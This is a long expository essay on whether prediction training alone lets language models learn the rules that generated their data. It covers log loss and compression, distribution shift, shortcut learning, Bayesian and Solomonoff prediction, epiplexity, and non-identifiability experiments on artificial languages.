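# Can prediction error alone teach a model which rules matter, and does that explain its brittleness?

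## What prediction training rewards, and what counts as brittleness

A large language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible continuation is. In the first stage of building it, called pretraining, developers have the model go through a very large collection of text and guess each next piece from what comes before. They adjust the model's internal numbers to make later guesses more accurate. They score the model only on its predictions and don't give it a grammar, the rules of arithmetic or the laws of physics.

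Prediction training has worked well enough that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, described most of modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. Yet networks that predict well also fail in ways that surprise their makers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that recognise cows on grassland but miss them on a beach. Image classification is also prediction, because the network predicts the label. Can prediction error teach a model the rules that matter, and if not, does that explain failures like this one? A "rule" here is any regularity that a model could use to make predictions, whether or not that regularity generated the data.

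### Log loss and code length

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". It takes the probability of "chocolate" after "I really like", does the same for each earlier token, and averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities.

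Suppose that after "I" the model gave "really" a probability of 1/8, then gave "like" 1/4 and "chocolate" 1/16. In base 2 the losses are 3, 2 and 4 bits, which makes 9 bits in total and 3 per token. If the model had given "chocolate" a probability of 1/2, the last loss would have been 1 bit. At one in a million it would have been about 20 bits, so a confident mistake adds a lot to the total. Perplexity, the measure in Pachocki's title, is 2 to the power of the average loss. Here it is 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

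The word "bits" is literal. The product of the three probabilities is 1/512, or 2 to the power of −9, which is the probability the model gave to the whole continuation. Arithmetic coding turns that probability into a file. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into pieces, one for each possible first token, with widths equal to their probabilities. It keeps the piece for the token that occurred, divides that piece in the same way for the second token, and so on. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) works through the string "AIXI". The letter A has probability 0.45 and leaves the interval from 0 to 0.45. An I after it has probability 0.6 and leaves the interval from 0.09 to 0.36. After all four letters, the code is 0101010. A more probable text ends in a wider interval, which takes fewer binary digits to identify. Anyone with the same model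 can reverse the steps to recover the text.

Arithmetic coding wastes very little. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, put the overhead at no more than 2 bits for a whole text, however long, so the 9-bit continuation above fits into 11. For texts from a source D and a model M, they bound the average code length by

H(D) + KL(D ‖ M) + 2.

H(D) is the entropy of the source, the lowest loss any model can achieve. KL(D ‖ M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the model's excess loss, the extra bits needed because its probabilities differ from the true ones. Training can reduce only this term. When it reaches zero, the model assigns the correct probability to everything the source produces. The formula does not depend on how the model computes those probabilities.

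Mazor and colleagues qualify the slogan that prediction is compression. They show that a good compressor can be turned back into an equally good predictor if it keeps its inputs in alphabetical order. Without that condition, the equivalence fails if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, on which much of cryptography relies). In that case, a fast program can perfectly compress the output of some sources, but every fast next-token predictor has an error far above the minimum possible because it can't exploit the compact description.

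The other qualification is that log loss ignores the size of the model. It counts the bits needed to encode the data once the model is in hand, but not the bits needed to write down the model. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.9% of their size. When they included the model, the total was about fourteen times the size of the original. *tufazip* (He, 2026) compressed the same amount of Wikipedia to 105.39 megabytes, or about 0.84 bits per byte of text, including the decoder. It uses a network that keeps learning as it works through the file, and the decoder repeats the same learning, so the full set of learned weights doesn't have to be sent. Still, a low log loss doesn't prove that a rule is short, because log loss doesn't include the rule's description length, which is the number of bits needed to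 write the rule down in a given language.

### Same source, different source

Developers test a model on data that they kept out of training. If the test data come from the same source as the training data, learning theorists call good performance statistical generalisation, and the theory behind it is solid. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard result. If n examples are drawn independently from a distribution, then for any model chosen in advance, the average loss on those examples will almost certainly be within an amount of order 1/√n of the expected loss on the whole distribution. With a hundred times as many examples, that margin shrinks about tenfold. With further work, the result extends to models selected by training, so reducing the loss on the sample also reduces it on new cases from the same distribution.

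But the guarantee applies only to new cases from the same distribution as the training data, and only to their average. A distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced the training data and the one that produces later cases. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a shift adds an extra term to the error, beyond the error from having a finite sample. More data from the original process reduces the sampling error but doesn't change the extra term.

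Shifts come in two kinds, and much confusion about brittleness comes from mixing them up. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs X changes, but the relation between input and answer Y, P(Y | X), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons. The pictures look different, but the correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat". Under concept shift, the relation itself changes. For language models, the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with unfamiliar vocabulary and style, and concept shift with a disapproving word that becomes slang for something good.

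A model that had the old meaning of that word exactly right will now get it wrong. Better training on the old text would not have helped, because the new usage did not exist yet. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) states more generally that no learner can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers, and that the only remedy is to learn again from new examples. Failure under concept shift is therefore weak evidence that a model had learned the wrong rule. The interesting failures are those where the model stops giving the right answer even though that answer has not changed.

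György and colleagues propose a demanding standard called exact learning, which they take from earlier learning theory. The relation between input and answer is fixed, and the model must have a small loss on every input, not just on average. They blame language models' unreliable deductive reasoning on a training objective that doesn't require this. They accept that the standard can't be met where only data define the task, as in image recognition, and they apply it only to reasoning, where the rules determine which answers are correct.

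### Two rules with the same loss

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right, so shape and position always indicated the same answer. In an invented example, a rule based on shape and a rule based on position each assign a probability of 0.99 to the answer they favor.

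| Picture | Share of training data | Probability of "star", by shape | Probability of "star", by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star in a star position | 1/2 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Moon in a moon position | 1/2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Star in a moon position | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Moon in a star position | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Both rules have a loss of about 0.015 bits per picture on the training data and on new pictures from the same source, so a million more of these pictures would not separate them. If someone instead places the objects at random, all four rows become equally common. The shape rule's loss stays at 0.015 bits, but the position rule now gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01 on half the pictures. Its loss on each of those is 6.6 bits, which raises its average loss to about 3.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin flip. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

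The training data cannot settle whether this is a covariate shift or a concept shift. As Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, a distribution fixes the probability of an answer only for inputs that it can produce, and for all other inputs that probability may take any value. The training distribution cannot produce the inputs in the two lower rows, so there is no old relation that could have changed or stayed the same. People who insist that a star remains a star wherever it sits are relying on a belief they did not get from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, and write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

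Their standard network with three fully connected layers learned to classify by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position stopped being informative. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have learned that rule. The two networks would learn different rules from the same data and loss. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another that fits the data equally well. The architecture contributes to this bias, as does every other assumption the designers build in, knowingly or not. A bias that excludes position does not guarantee that the network learns shape, though. The moons were also smaller than the stars, so a network could succeed by counting white pixels, and it would fail if the sizes changed.

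Position and pixel count are shortcuts in this task, meaning rules that fit the training data but fail where they disagree with the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues popularized the term in deep learning, using it to group problems that researchers had known as dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect. They also distinguished shortcuts from overfitting. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new ones from the same source, so an ordinary test exposes it, whereas a shortcut works on both. One of their cases is a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but poorly on those from new hospitals. It had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token visible in the image, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there.

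Brittleness is a large loss of accuracy after a change that leaves the intended rule valid. The pneumonia detector was brittle, because pneumonia looks the same in a new hospital. The language model that makes errors on new slang is out of date rather than brittle. Shortcuts are one cause of brittleness, but a model could also have roughly the right rule and apply it badly to inputs that were rare in training. Shortcuts also don't always lead to visible brittleness. A classifier that uses grass to identify cows will do fine as long as the cows in its images are on grass.

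### Four questions about a rule

Whether prediction can teach a model "which rules matter" is several questions. A model identifies the shape rule if it ends up with that rule rather than the position rule. Justifying the shape rule requires evidence that favours shape over position, and the star and moon pictures contain none. A network could learn the shape rule because its architecture happens to favour it, even though its data give no reason to prefer it.

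Organising the rule for reuse means storing shape in a form that also serves other tasks, such as telling stars from crosses or counting the moons in a crowded picture. A network might classify every star and moon correctly using a collection of special cases that is useless for anything else. Whether the rule was worth finding is a separate question. Log loss implicitly ranks rules by how many bits they save on the data at hand, so a common punctuation habit can rank above a law of physics that the text rarely touches on.

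### Prediction-only and post-trained models

A commercial chatbot is a poor test of these questions because its training includes more than prediction. After pretraining, developers train the model further on examples of wanted behaviour or by reward, a stage called post-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reward stage, where Anthropic's models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code.

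In late 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models, which made it clearer how much that stage adds. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 and 149 and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The loss also barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, but warns that changes in how the models split text into tokens may distort the comparison. For models with downloadable weights, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, November 2026) estimates that capability at a fixed pretraining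 loss rises about half as fast as capability at the frontier of such models (52%, 95% interval 35% to 75%).

So a deployed model's successes and failures don't show what prediction alone can teach, since post-training may have caused either. The cleanest evidence comes from models that researchers train by prediction alone, on data whose rules they wrote themselves.

### Four positions

Some theorists, drawing on the mathematics of universal prediction, hold that a predictor close enough to the lowest achievable loss must have the right rules, because wrong ones eventually increase the loss. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) reply in *Position* that models with the same test loss can behave very differently on inputs outside the training distribution, and that inductive bias determines which behaviour appears. Researchers in causal inference object that passive observation, however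 extensive, generally cannot establish what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable. Some philosophers of explanation hold that a rule's worth does not depend on prediction, so even a perfect predictor could lack what makes one rule a better explanation than another.

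## The view that good enough prediction requires the right rules

The best-known informal argument for this view comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. He argued that to compress the statistical patterns in text well, a model has to capture whatever in the world causes them. People's thoughts, feelings and ideas shape what they write, so in his view a good enough predictor of their writing would have to work those out too.

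*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example that Sutskever gave in 2019. A murder mystery builds up to the sentence that names the culprit, and a model that predicts the name must have worked out from the clues who did it. With eight equally plausible suspects, a model that guesses at random has a loss of 3 bits on the name, while one that has solved the case has almost none. But averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, those 3 bits add only 0.00003 bits per token. A model can therefore get very close to the lowest possible loss without solving any mysteries. It could also reduce the 3-bit loss with a shortcut, such as picking the least suspicious character. So the argument applies only when the excess loss is extremely small.

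Shortcuts require more code when the data are varied. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, use the term "exception tax" for the extra code length a shortcut needs whenever its pattern breaks. They argue that this extra length grows roughly in proportion to the number of exceptions, whereas a rule that holds everywhere adds to the code length only once. In the example of the stars and moons, the position rule needs about 6.6 more bits than the shape rule for each picture that breaks the pattern. If the shape rule takes 10,000 more bits to write down, it gives the shorter total description after about 1,500 such pictures. Log loss, which ignores the length of the rule, is lower for the shape rule from the first exception.

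The original star and moon pictures, however, contained no exceptions, so this pressure was absent. Dittrich and Kinne similarly expect compression to favour causal rules only if the environments differ in ways that resemble interventions. Their proposal is a framework with testable predictions rather than an experimental result.

Sutskever did not think that the models of 2025 had reached this kind of understanding. He judged that they "generalize dramatically worse than people" (Patel, 2025, *Ilya Sutskever*). Leading models had gone through post-training by then, so the fault need not lie in prediction.

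### Why many sources lead to a Bayesian predictor

The formal argument starts from the fact that a large dataset has many sources. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, review the theory. Suppose each training sequence arises in two steps. Chance picks a source ν with probability w(ν), and that source then produces a sequence x with probability ν(x). The probability of x in the data as a whole is a weighted average over the sources, called a mixture:

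ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x).

These are the true probabilities of the data, so a network with no excess loss must make the same predictions as ξ.

Predicting with ξ one token at a time is Bayesian inference. The probability of the next token is again a weighted average of the sources' predictions, but the weight of each source ν is now proportional to w(ν) multiplied by the probability that ν gave to the text so far. Sources that predicted the text better therefore gain weight relative to the others.

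In an invented dataset, 99% of the sequences come from a fair coin and 1% from a coin with two heads. This is how the mixture responds to an unbroken run of heads:

| Heads so far | Weight of the two-headed coin | Probability that the next flip is heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.505 |
| 5 | 24% | 0.62 |
| 7 | 56% | 0.78 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.96 |
| 20 | 99.99% | 0.99995 |

A single tail would reduce the weight of the two-headed coin to zero. The network does this reweighting as it reads, so its parameters don't need to change after training. Genewein and colleagues use this to explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

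How much does the mixture lose by not knowing the source in advance? Let μ be the true source and w its weight. The sum that defines ξ(x) includes the term w μ(x), and none of the other terms is negative, so ξ(x) is at least w μ(x). Taking negative logarithms gives

−log ξ(x) ≤ −log μ(x) + log(1/w).

The mixture therefore uses at most log(1/w) more bits than a predictor that knew the source from the start. For the two-headed coin, this limit is about 6.6 bits, however long the sequence is. Because the total excess loss is limited, the average excess loss per flip shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows.

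A limit on total squared error follows. The squared error at each step is the sum, over every possible next token, of the squared difference between the mixture's probability and the true source's. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) gives the standard inequality that the expected total over all steps is at most ln 2 times the expected excess loss in bits. This total is therefore at most ln(1/w). For the two-headed coin, the limit is 4.6 and the actual total is about 2.9. A source that is ten times rarer raises the limit by only 2.3.

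This guarantee requires the true source to have some weight in the training data. It also assumes the network matches the mixture exactly, and Li and Teng show that even a slightly imperfect fit can badly weaken the guarantee for rare sources.

### Networks compared with the exact answer

For some families of sources, an exact algorithm can compute the mixture's predictions, so researchers can compare a trained network with it. Genewein and colleagues review early work that did this with LSTMs, networks that read one symbol at a time and keep a running memory. After training on sequences of coin flips, the LSTMs matched the exact Bayesian predictions on new sequences, and their internal states corresponded to the counts of heads and tails that an exact predictor keeps.

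A harder test used coins whose bias changed at unannounced moments. LSTMs and Transformers (the architecture behind large language models) learned to drop their old estimate of the bias soon after a change. Over 256 flips, their total loss differed from that of the exact algorithm by around a hundredth of a nat (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained Transformers and LSTMs to predict sequences in which each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. On sequences of 256 bits, the length used in training, the largest Transformer's predictions almost matched the exact ones. On sequences of 1,024 bits from the same sources, the exact algorithm still worked perfectly and the LSTMs got somewhat worse, but the Transformers failed badly. The researchers think the likely cause is how the Transformers mark each symbol's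 position, since training never included positions beyond 256. Almost perfect prediction at the training length therefore did not prevent brittleness, because what the Transformers had learned did not carry over to longer sequences.

Nobody can compute the exact mixture for large language models, and indirect tests have given mixed results. Genewein and colleagues report that Falck and colleagues tested a condition that Bayesian predictors must meet when the order of the examples carries no information. If such a predictor generates the next examples itself and updates on them, its prediction should stay the same on average. State-of-the-art models systematically violated this condition. This shows that real models are some way from the lowest possible loss. It doesn't refute the theory, which applies only at that point.

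### Solomonoff's universal predictor

A mixture can only settle on a source that it includes. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture of everything that a computer program can generate. Imagine feeding random coin flips as a program to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2 to the power of −ℓ. Solomonoff's universal prior gives each string x the total probability of all programs p whose output begins with x:

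M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)).

A program that is 10 bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. But M includes every program that fits the data, unlike a learner that keeps only the shortest one.

For this mixture, the limit on total squared error becomes K(μ) ln 2, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true source. The limit therefore applies to any source that a program can simulate, without a list of candidates. K(μ) depends somewhat on the machine, because a rule may be shorter in one programming language than in another. But for any two machines, the difference is at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the rule.

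The simplest case is a source with no randomness. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that if the shortest program for a stream of bits has N bits, Solomonoff's method makes fewer than N errors and then predicts perfectly. Each error eliminates programs holding at least half of the remaining weight, because those programs predicted the same wrong bit. The right program starts with a weight of 2^(−N) and never drops out, so the total weight cannot halve more than N times.

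The result also covers distribution shifts. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) adapts it to a learner that sees an input, predicts its label and then sees the correct label. The inputs can come from anywhere and in any order, such as photographs of animals outdoors followed by photographs of animals indoors. As long as a single program relates inputs to labels throughout, the expected total excess loss is at most the length of that program.

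With the star and moon pictures, a mixture that gave equal weight to the shape and position rules would be brittle for only one picture. On the first star in a moon position, it would give "star" a probability of 0.5 and lose 1 bit. After updating on the correct label, it would put 99% of its weight on the shape rule and lose about 0.03 bits on the next such picture.

Trained networks don't automatically have this protection, for two reasons. First, the guarantee limits the total loss but not when it occurs, so most of it may come right after a shift, and the learner recovers only if it keeps receiving correct labels. Second, training on the original pictures doesn't favor keeping both rules, because using position alone gives exactly the same loss as dividing the weight between position and shape.

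### Training networks on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to bring networks closer to Solomonoff's predictor through their training data. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and trained networks to predict the output, which was at most 256 symbols long. Shorter programs came up more often, so the frequency of each output approximated its probability under the universal prior. They proved that these frequencies approach the prior as the limits on program length and running time grow without bound.

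Larger networks predicted better, and outputs of longer programs were harder to predict. All the networks did better than a benchmark computed from a shortened version of the program behind each output, although the networks never saw the programs. But the benchmark was loose, and nobody could compute the ideal predictor's loss for comparison. The researchers also tested the networks on fifteen tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The Transformers' accuracy rose slightly, which is modest evidence that random programs taught them something reusable. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the networks share the universality of Solomonoff's method.

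Most random programs produce dull output. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that developers can favour interesting programs and still have a universal mixture, as long as every program keeps some chance of appearing. In their experiments, a simple way of favouring them made interesting programs 137 times as common. Genewein and colleagues see this theorem as perhaps the strongest justification for training on large collections of text, code and mathematics, which they regard as a biased but roughly universal sample of programs. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to these collections, since human writing doesn't cover the output of every program. It's also hard to say what counts as a separate source in internet text.

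### Structure that the generating program never mentions

Solomonoff's predictor has unlimited computing power. Finzi and colleagues ask what a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and find that such a learner may need to learn more than is in the program that generated the data.

The main illustration of this view is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives a step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. There are no objects in these rules, but recognisable patterns appear as the game runs. Some, called gliders, travel across the grid and collide with others in predictable ways. With enough computing power, anyone can predict the grid a thousand steps ahead by applying the rules a thousand times. A learner without that much computing power can still predict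 a good deal by recognising the patterns, working out their speeds and learning what their collisions produce.

Finzi and colleagues call the amount of such structure epiplexity. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

which is the length of the program plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data X with it. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of the data. The second term measures what still looks random to a learner with that time limit. Pure noise has almost no epiplexity because a very short program predicts it as well as any other. A simple repeating pattern has little for the same reason. For a neural network, the area between the loss curve during training and the final loss gives a rough estimate.

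Finzi and colleagues measured epiplexity on simpler systems than the Game of Life, in which each cell in a row changes according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the models quickly learned to predict well. Under rule 30, which produces apparent randomness, they made no progress. Under rule 54, which produces complex moving patterns, the loss fell slowly throughout training and the estimated epiplexity was high. The amount the models could learn therefore differed greatly between rules of equal length.

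Another experiment with rule 54 compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that worked through the intermediate rows. With little computing power, the direct model did better, and its epiplexity at first increased with more training. Beyond a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step model suddenly did better, and the best description of the data became much shorter. Finzi and colleagues think this model had probably found the short rule. The experiment shows the kind of behaviour their formal definition of emergence describes, though they have not proved that the Game of Life meets that definition.

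This is evidence that prediction finds the right rules, if "right" includes higher-level regularities such as the movement of gliders. But a model with too little computing power learned those regularities instead of the rule that generated the data, and they are only approximations. Such a model would probably fail on an unusual starting row in which the familiar patterns never formed, although the generating rule would still work.

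Finzi and colleagues also built a mathematical version of the murder mystery. A random process with eight symbols chose each next symbol according to a table of probabilities, and the model saw part of the table followed by 512 symbols of output. The program that generated the output only looked up probabilities in the table and contained no method for inferring them. To predict the output as well as possible, the model had to use the probabilities it was given and estimate the missing ones from the symbols. Training on prediction taught it to do the first and then the second, until its loss matched the theoretical minimum for using both methods.

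### Does more structure mean better transfer?

To test whether such structure helps outside the training distribution, Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final board, and the other put the board first. The second format is harder to predict because the model must work backwards from the board, and it had higher loss and higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the two groups of models were equally good at chess puzzles, but those trained on the harder format were significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

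Finzi and colleagues' analysis of another team's experiment supports the same conclusion. That team trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 125 billion tokens and steered training towards the kinds of text on which loss was falling fastest. This gave higher estimated epiplexity than ordinary sampling, and better results on seven tasks and two unfamiliar collections of text. Finzi and colleagues also found more epiplexity in web text than in chess games, and least in small images, where over 99% of the information was random relative to the model. They suggest that this difference helps explain why training on text transfers more broadly.

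These are correlations from a few comparisons, and Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity is "not a guarantee of OOD generalization to specific tasks" (OOD stands for out-of-distribution). Epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, but a new task may require different structure. The chess result also complicates the case for prediction, since the data with the higher loss produced better transfer. Loss measures what remains unpredictable, so it can't alone show how much a model has learned.

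### Hidden rules that a model can state

A model could use a rule to predict without being able to do anything else with it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether language models could also state what they had inferred. In one of five tasks, they trained a model on the distances between known cities and a place identified only by a code. No single example was enough to identify the place. When asked, the model could say that the place was Paris, and it could answer questions that depended on this, such as what people eat there.

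The models did this without writing out any reasoning first. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5. Training on the examples sometimes worked where putting them in the prompt did not, so the models weren't just relying on in-context learning. These models had already been through post-training, but they learned the new information through further training to predict text. The experiments show that a model can learn a rule from scattered prediction examples in a form it can state and combine with other knowledge.

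Later experiments extended this to other kinds of hidden information. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that models could describe the behaviour shown in their training examples without having been given a description of it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* tested the reverse, training GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots without any sample conversations. GPT-4o could then correctly name at least one of the chatbots when shown its typical replies. Other researchers have found that models absorb more from sources that later training data confirms than from sources it contradicts. These results are hard to explain if models only store surface patterns. However, the hidden facts were simple, and the models had already learned a great deal about cities and chatbots.

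### The no-free-lunch theorem

A classic objection is that no method of learning can be better than any other in general. David Wolpert proved versions of this claim, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, in the 1990s. Suppose there are twenty inputs, each with the answer yes or no, and a learner has seen ten of them. There are 1,024 ways to fill in the other ten answers. If all are equally likely, each unseen answer is as likely to be yes as no, so every learner gets five out of ten right on average, whatever it learned from the first ten.

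Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues replied in 2023 that real data are nothing like a random draw from all possible datasets. Nearly all possible datasets are incompressible, because there are too few short programs to describe them. Fewer than one string in 2^c can be shortened by c bits or more, so fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by 10 bits or more. He's program shortened a billion bytes of Wikipedia by almost 900 million bytes, even counting the size of the decoder. A random string of that length has less than a one in 2^(7 billion) chance of compressing so well.

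Goldblum and colleagues also argued that neural networks share the real world's bias towards simplicity. They found that networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields, and that language models tended to produce simple sequences even before training. Compression tests by Delétang and colleagues are consistent with this argument. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained on text, reduced image data to 48.0% of its original size, compared with 61.7% for the image format PNG. It reduced speech recordings to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. These figures exclude the size of the model. A Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, also trained on text, made both kinds of data more than twice as large, so the architecture alone doesn't guarantee a bias that works across fields.

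The reply shows that the theorem is not a good argument against learning from data, because the theorem assumes that all answers are equally likely, which is far from true in our world. But the case for prediction then depends on the learner's inductive bias matching the world's regularities. If data are compressible, some compact rule describes them, but several different rules may describe them equally well.

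### A predictor that nobody can run

The other objection is that Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable. Computing M exactly would mean finding every program whose output begins with the data. Some programs run forever without producing anything more, and no general procedure can identify them all. Grau-Moya and colleagues accept that matching the predictor exactly would take infinite time.

Bushnaq answers with a version of the predictor that only uses programs within fixed limits on length, time and memory. Its total expected loss is at most the loss of any such program plus that program's length in bits. Over a long sequence, it therefore predicts nearly as well as the best program within those limits. The theory still works as an account of prediction, but this weakens the claim about rules, because the best program within the limits may not contain the rule that generated the data.

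The extreme case comes from cryptography, where a pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a small random seed into a long sequence. If the program and seed together took a few thousand bits, a predictor with unlimited computing time would make at most a few thousand errors in total. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, to any learner with a practical amount of computing time, a secure generator's output looks almost entirely random and contains almost no learnable structure.

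For neural networks, Bushnaq replaces program length with a measure of how common a good solution is among the network's possible parameter settings. If one setting in a million gives nearly the same predictions as a good predictor on every possible input, finding it takes about 20 bits. The resulting guarantee again holds under distribution shifts, but it applies to a learner that updates its beliefs over all possible settings, which ordinary training does not do. No one has proven that networks favour rules the way Solomonoff's prior favours short programs, and Bushnaq suspects that some architectures do not.

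## The view that equal loss leaves the rule undecided

The shape rule and the position rule had the same loss because they disagreed only on pictures that the source never produced. Reizinger and colleagues call this kind of problem non-identifiability. A property of a model is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data fixes it uniquely. For example, suppose the data depend only on the sum of two numbers. A sum of 10 could come from 3 and 7 or from 4 and 6, and even an infinite sample would not show which.

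Statisticians have long known about non-identifiability. A standard example is that different causal models can fit the same observations. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google drew attention to a version of this problem in machine learning, which they called underspecification. They trained groups of models that differed only in their random starting points. The models did equally well on ordinary test data but behaved differently on harder tests, such as classifying eye scans from a type of camera absent from the training data. Reizinger and colleagues extend the argument to language models.

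### A language with two rules

Their simplest example is an artificial language in which every string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb". Each string obeys a counting rule (equal numbers of a's and b's) and an ordering rule (no a after a b). The prompt "abaa" breaks the ordering rule, so no continuation can make it legal, but a model can still satisfy the counting rule by adding two b's.

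Training doesn't determine what a model predicts after a string breaks a rule. A perfect model of this language gives the third token of "abaa" a probability of zero, because an a can't follow a b. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model's later predictions are multiplied by zero and don't affect the loss.

Reizinger and colleagues trained small Transformers on strings of up to 256 symbols, then tested them on eight-symbol prompts that broke the ordering rule. They also trained two other groups with an additional loss on continuations of illegal prompts. These extra examples kept the counting rule in one group and broke it by one symbol in the other.

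| Training | Loss on legal strings | Illegal prompts completed with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Extra examples that broke the counting rule | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Extra examples that kept the counting rule | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses differ, but only by about as much as they normally vary between runs. The extra examples show that models with almost the same loss can behave very differently, but not that ordinary training would ever produce the model that always breaks the rule. Ordinary training produced models that followed the counting rule on 34% to 63% of the prompts, depending on the run, whereas untrained networks never did. Since nothing in the loss rewarded following the rule, Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias.

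### The same test on other architectures

Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, asked whether this bias is specific to Transformers. They trained networks on six artificial languages, each defined by two rules, then gave them prompts that broke one rule and checked whether the completed strings kept the other. Besides Transformers and LSTMs, they tested xLSTM, an extended LSTM, and Mamba, a newer design that replaces the Transformer's attention mechanism. A simple linear model could not learn the languages at all. The table shows how often the other models kept the remaining rule. Chance is the rate for a model that picks every token at random.

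| Rule still possible to keep | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of a's (prompt should have started with b) | 50% | 86% | 68% | 59% | 45% |
| Even number of a's (b's should have come before a's) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 7% |
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 15% | 38% | 44% | 30% | 66% |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.3% | 7% | 12% | 10% | 19% |
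| Square brackets paired and nested | 13% | 54% | 69% | 64% | 98% |
| Square brackets paired, nesting not required | 13% | 100% | 77% | 68% | 98% |

No architecture did best on every language. Transformers were good at matching quantities and brackets but bad at telling odd from even, a task other researchers had already found hard for them. Loss predicted the ranking poorly. On the language with a's, b's and c's, the Transformers had the highest loss of these four architectures (0.024, against 0.017 for the others), yet they kept the counting rule most often. In the second row, the losses were all between 0.037 and 0.039, while accuracy ranged from 7% to 100%.

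These figures average the best accuracy that each of five runs reached at any point in training, so they overstate the models' typical performance, and some runs differed enormously. The strange prompts explain only part of the 7%. The same Transformers kept the even-number rule on only 16% of legal prompts, so they had not reliably learned it. Whether the count is even only affects where a string may end, and a model can apparently ignore that with little increase in its average loss.

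### Prompts that are only rare

Almost any string has some chance of appearing in a large collection of real text. If every string does, only one set of predictions achieves the lowest possible loss, and the argument from impossible prompts no longer applies. Reizinger and colleagues therefore define a weaker condition. A property is ε-non-identifiable if a model can lack it with an excess loss of at most ε, however small ε is.

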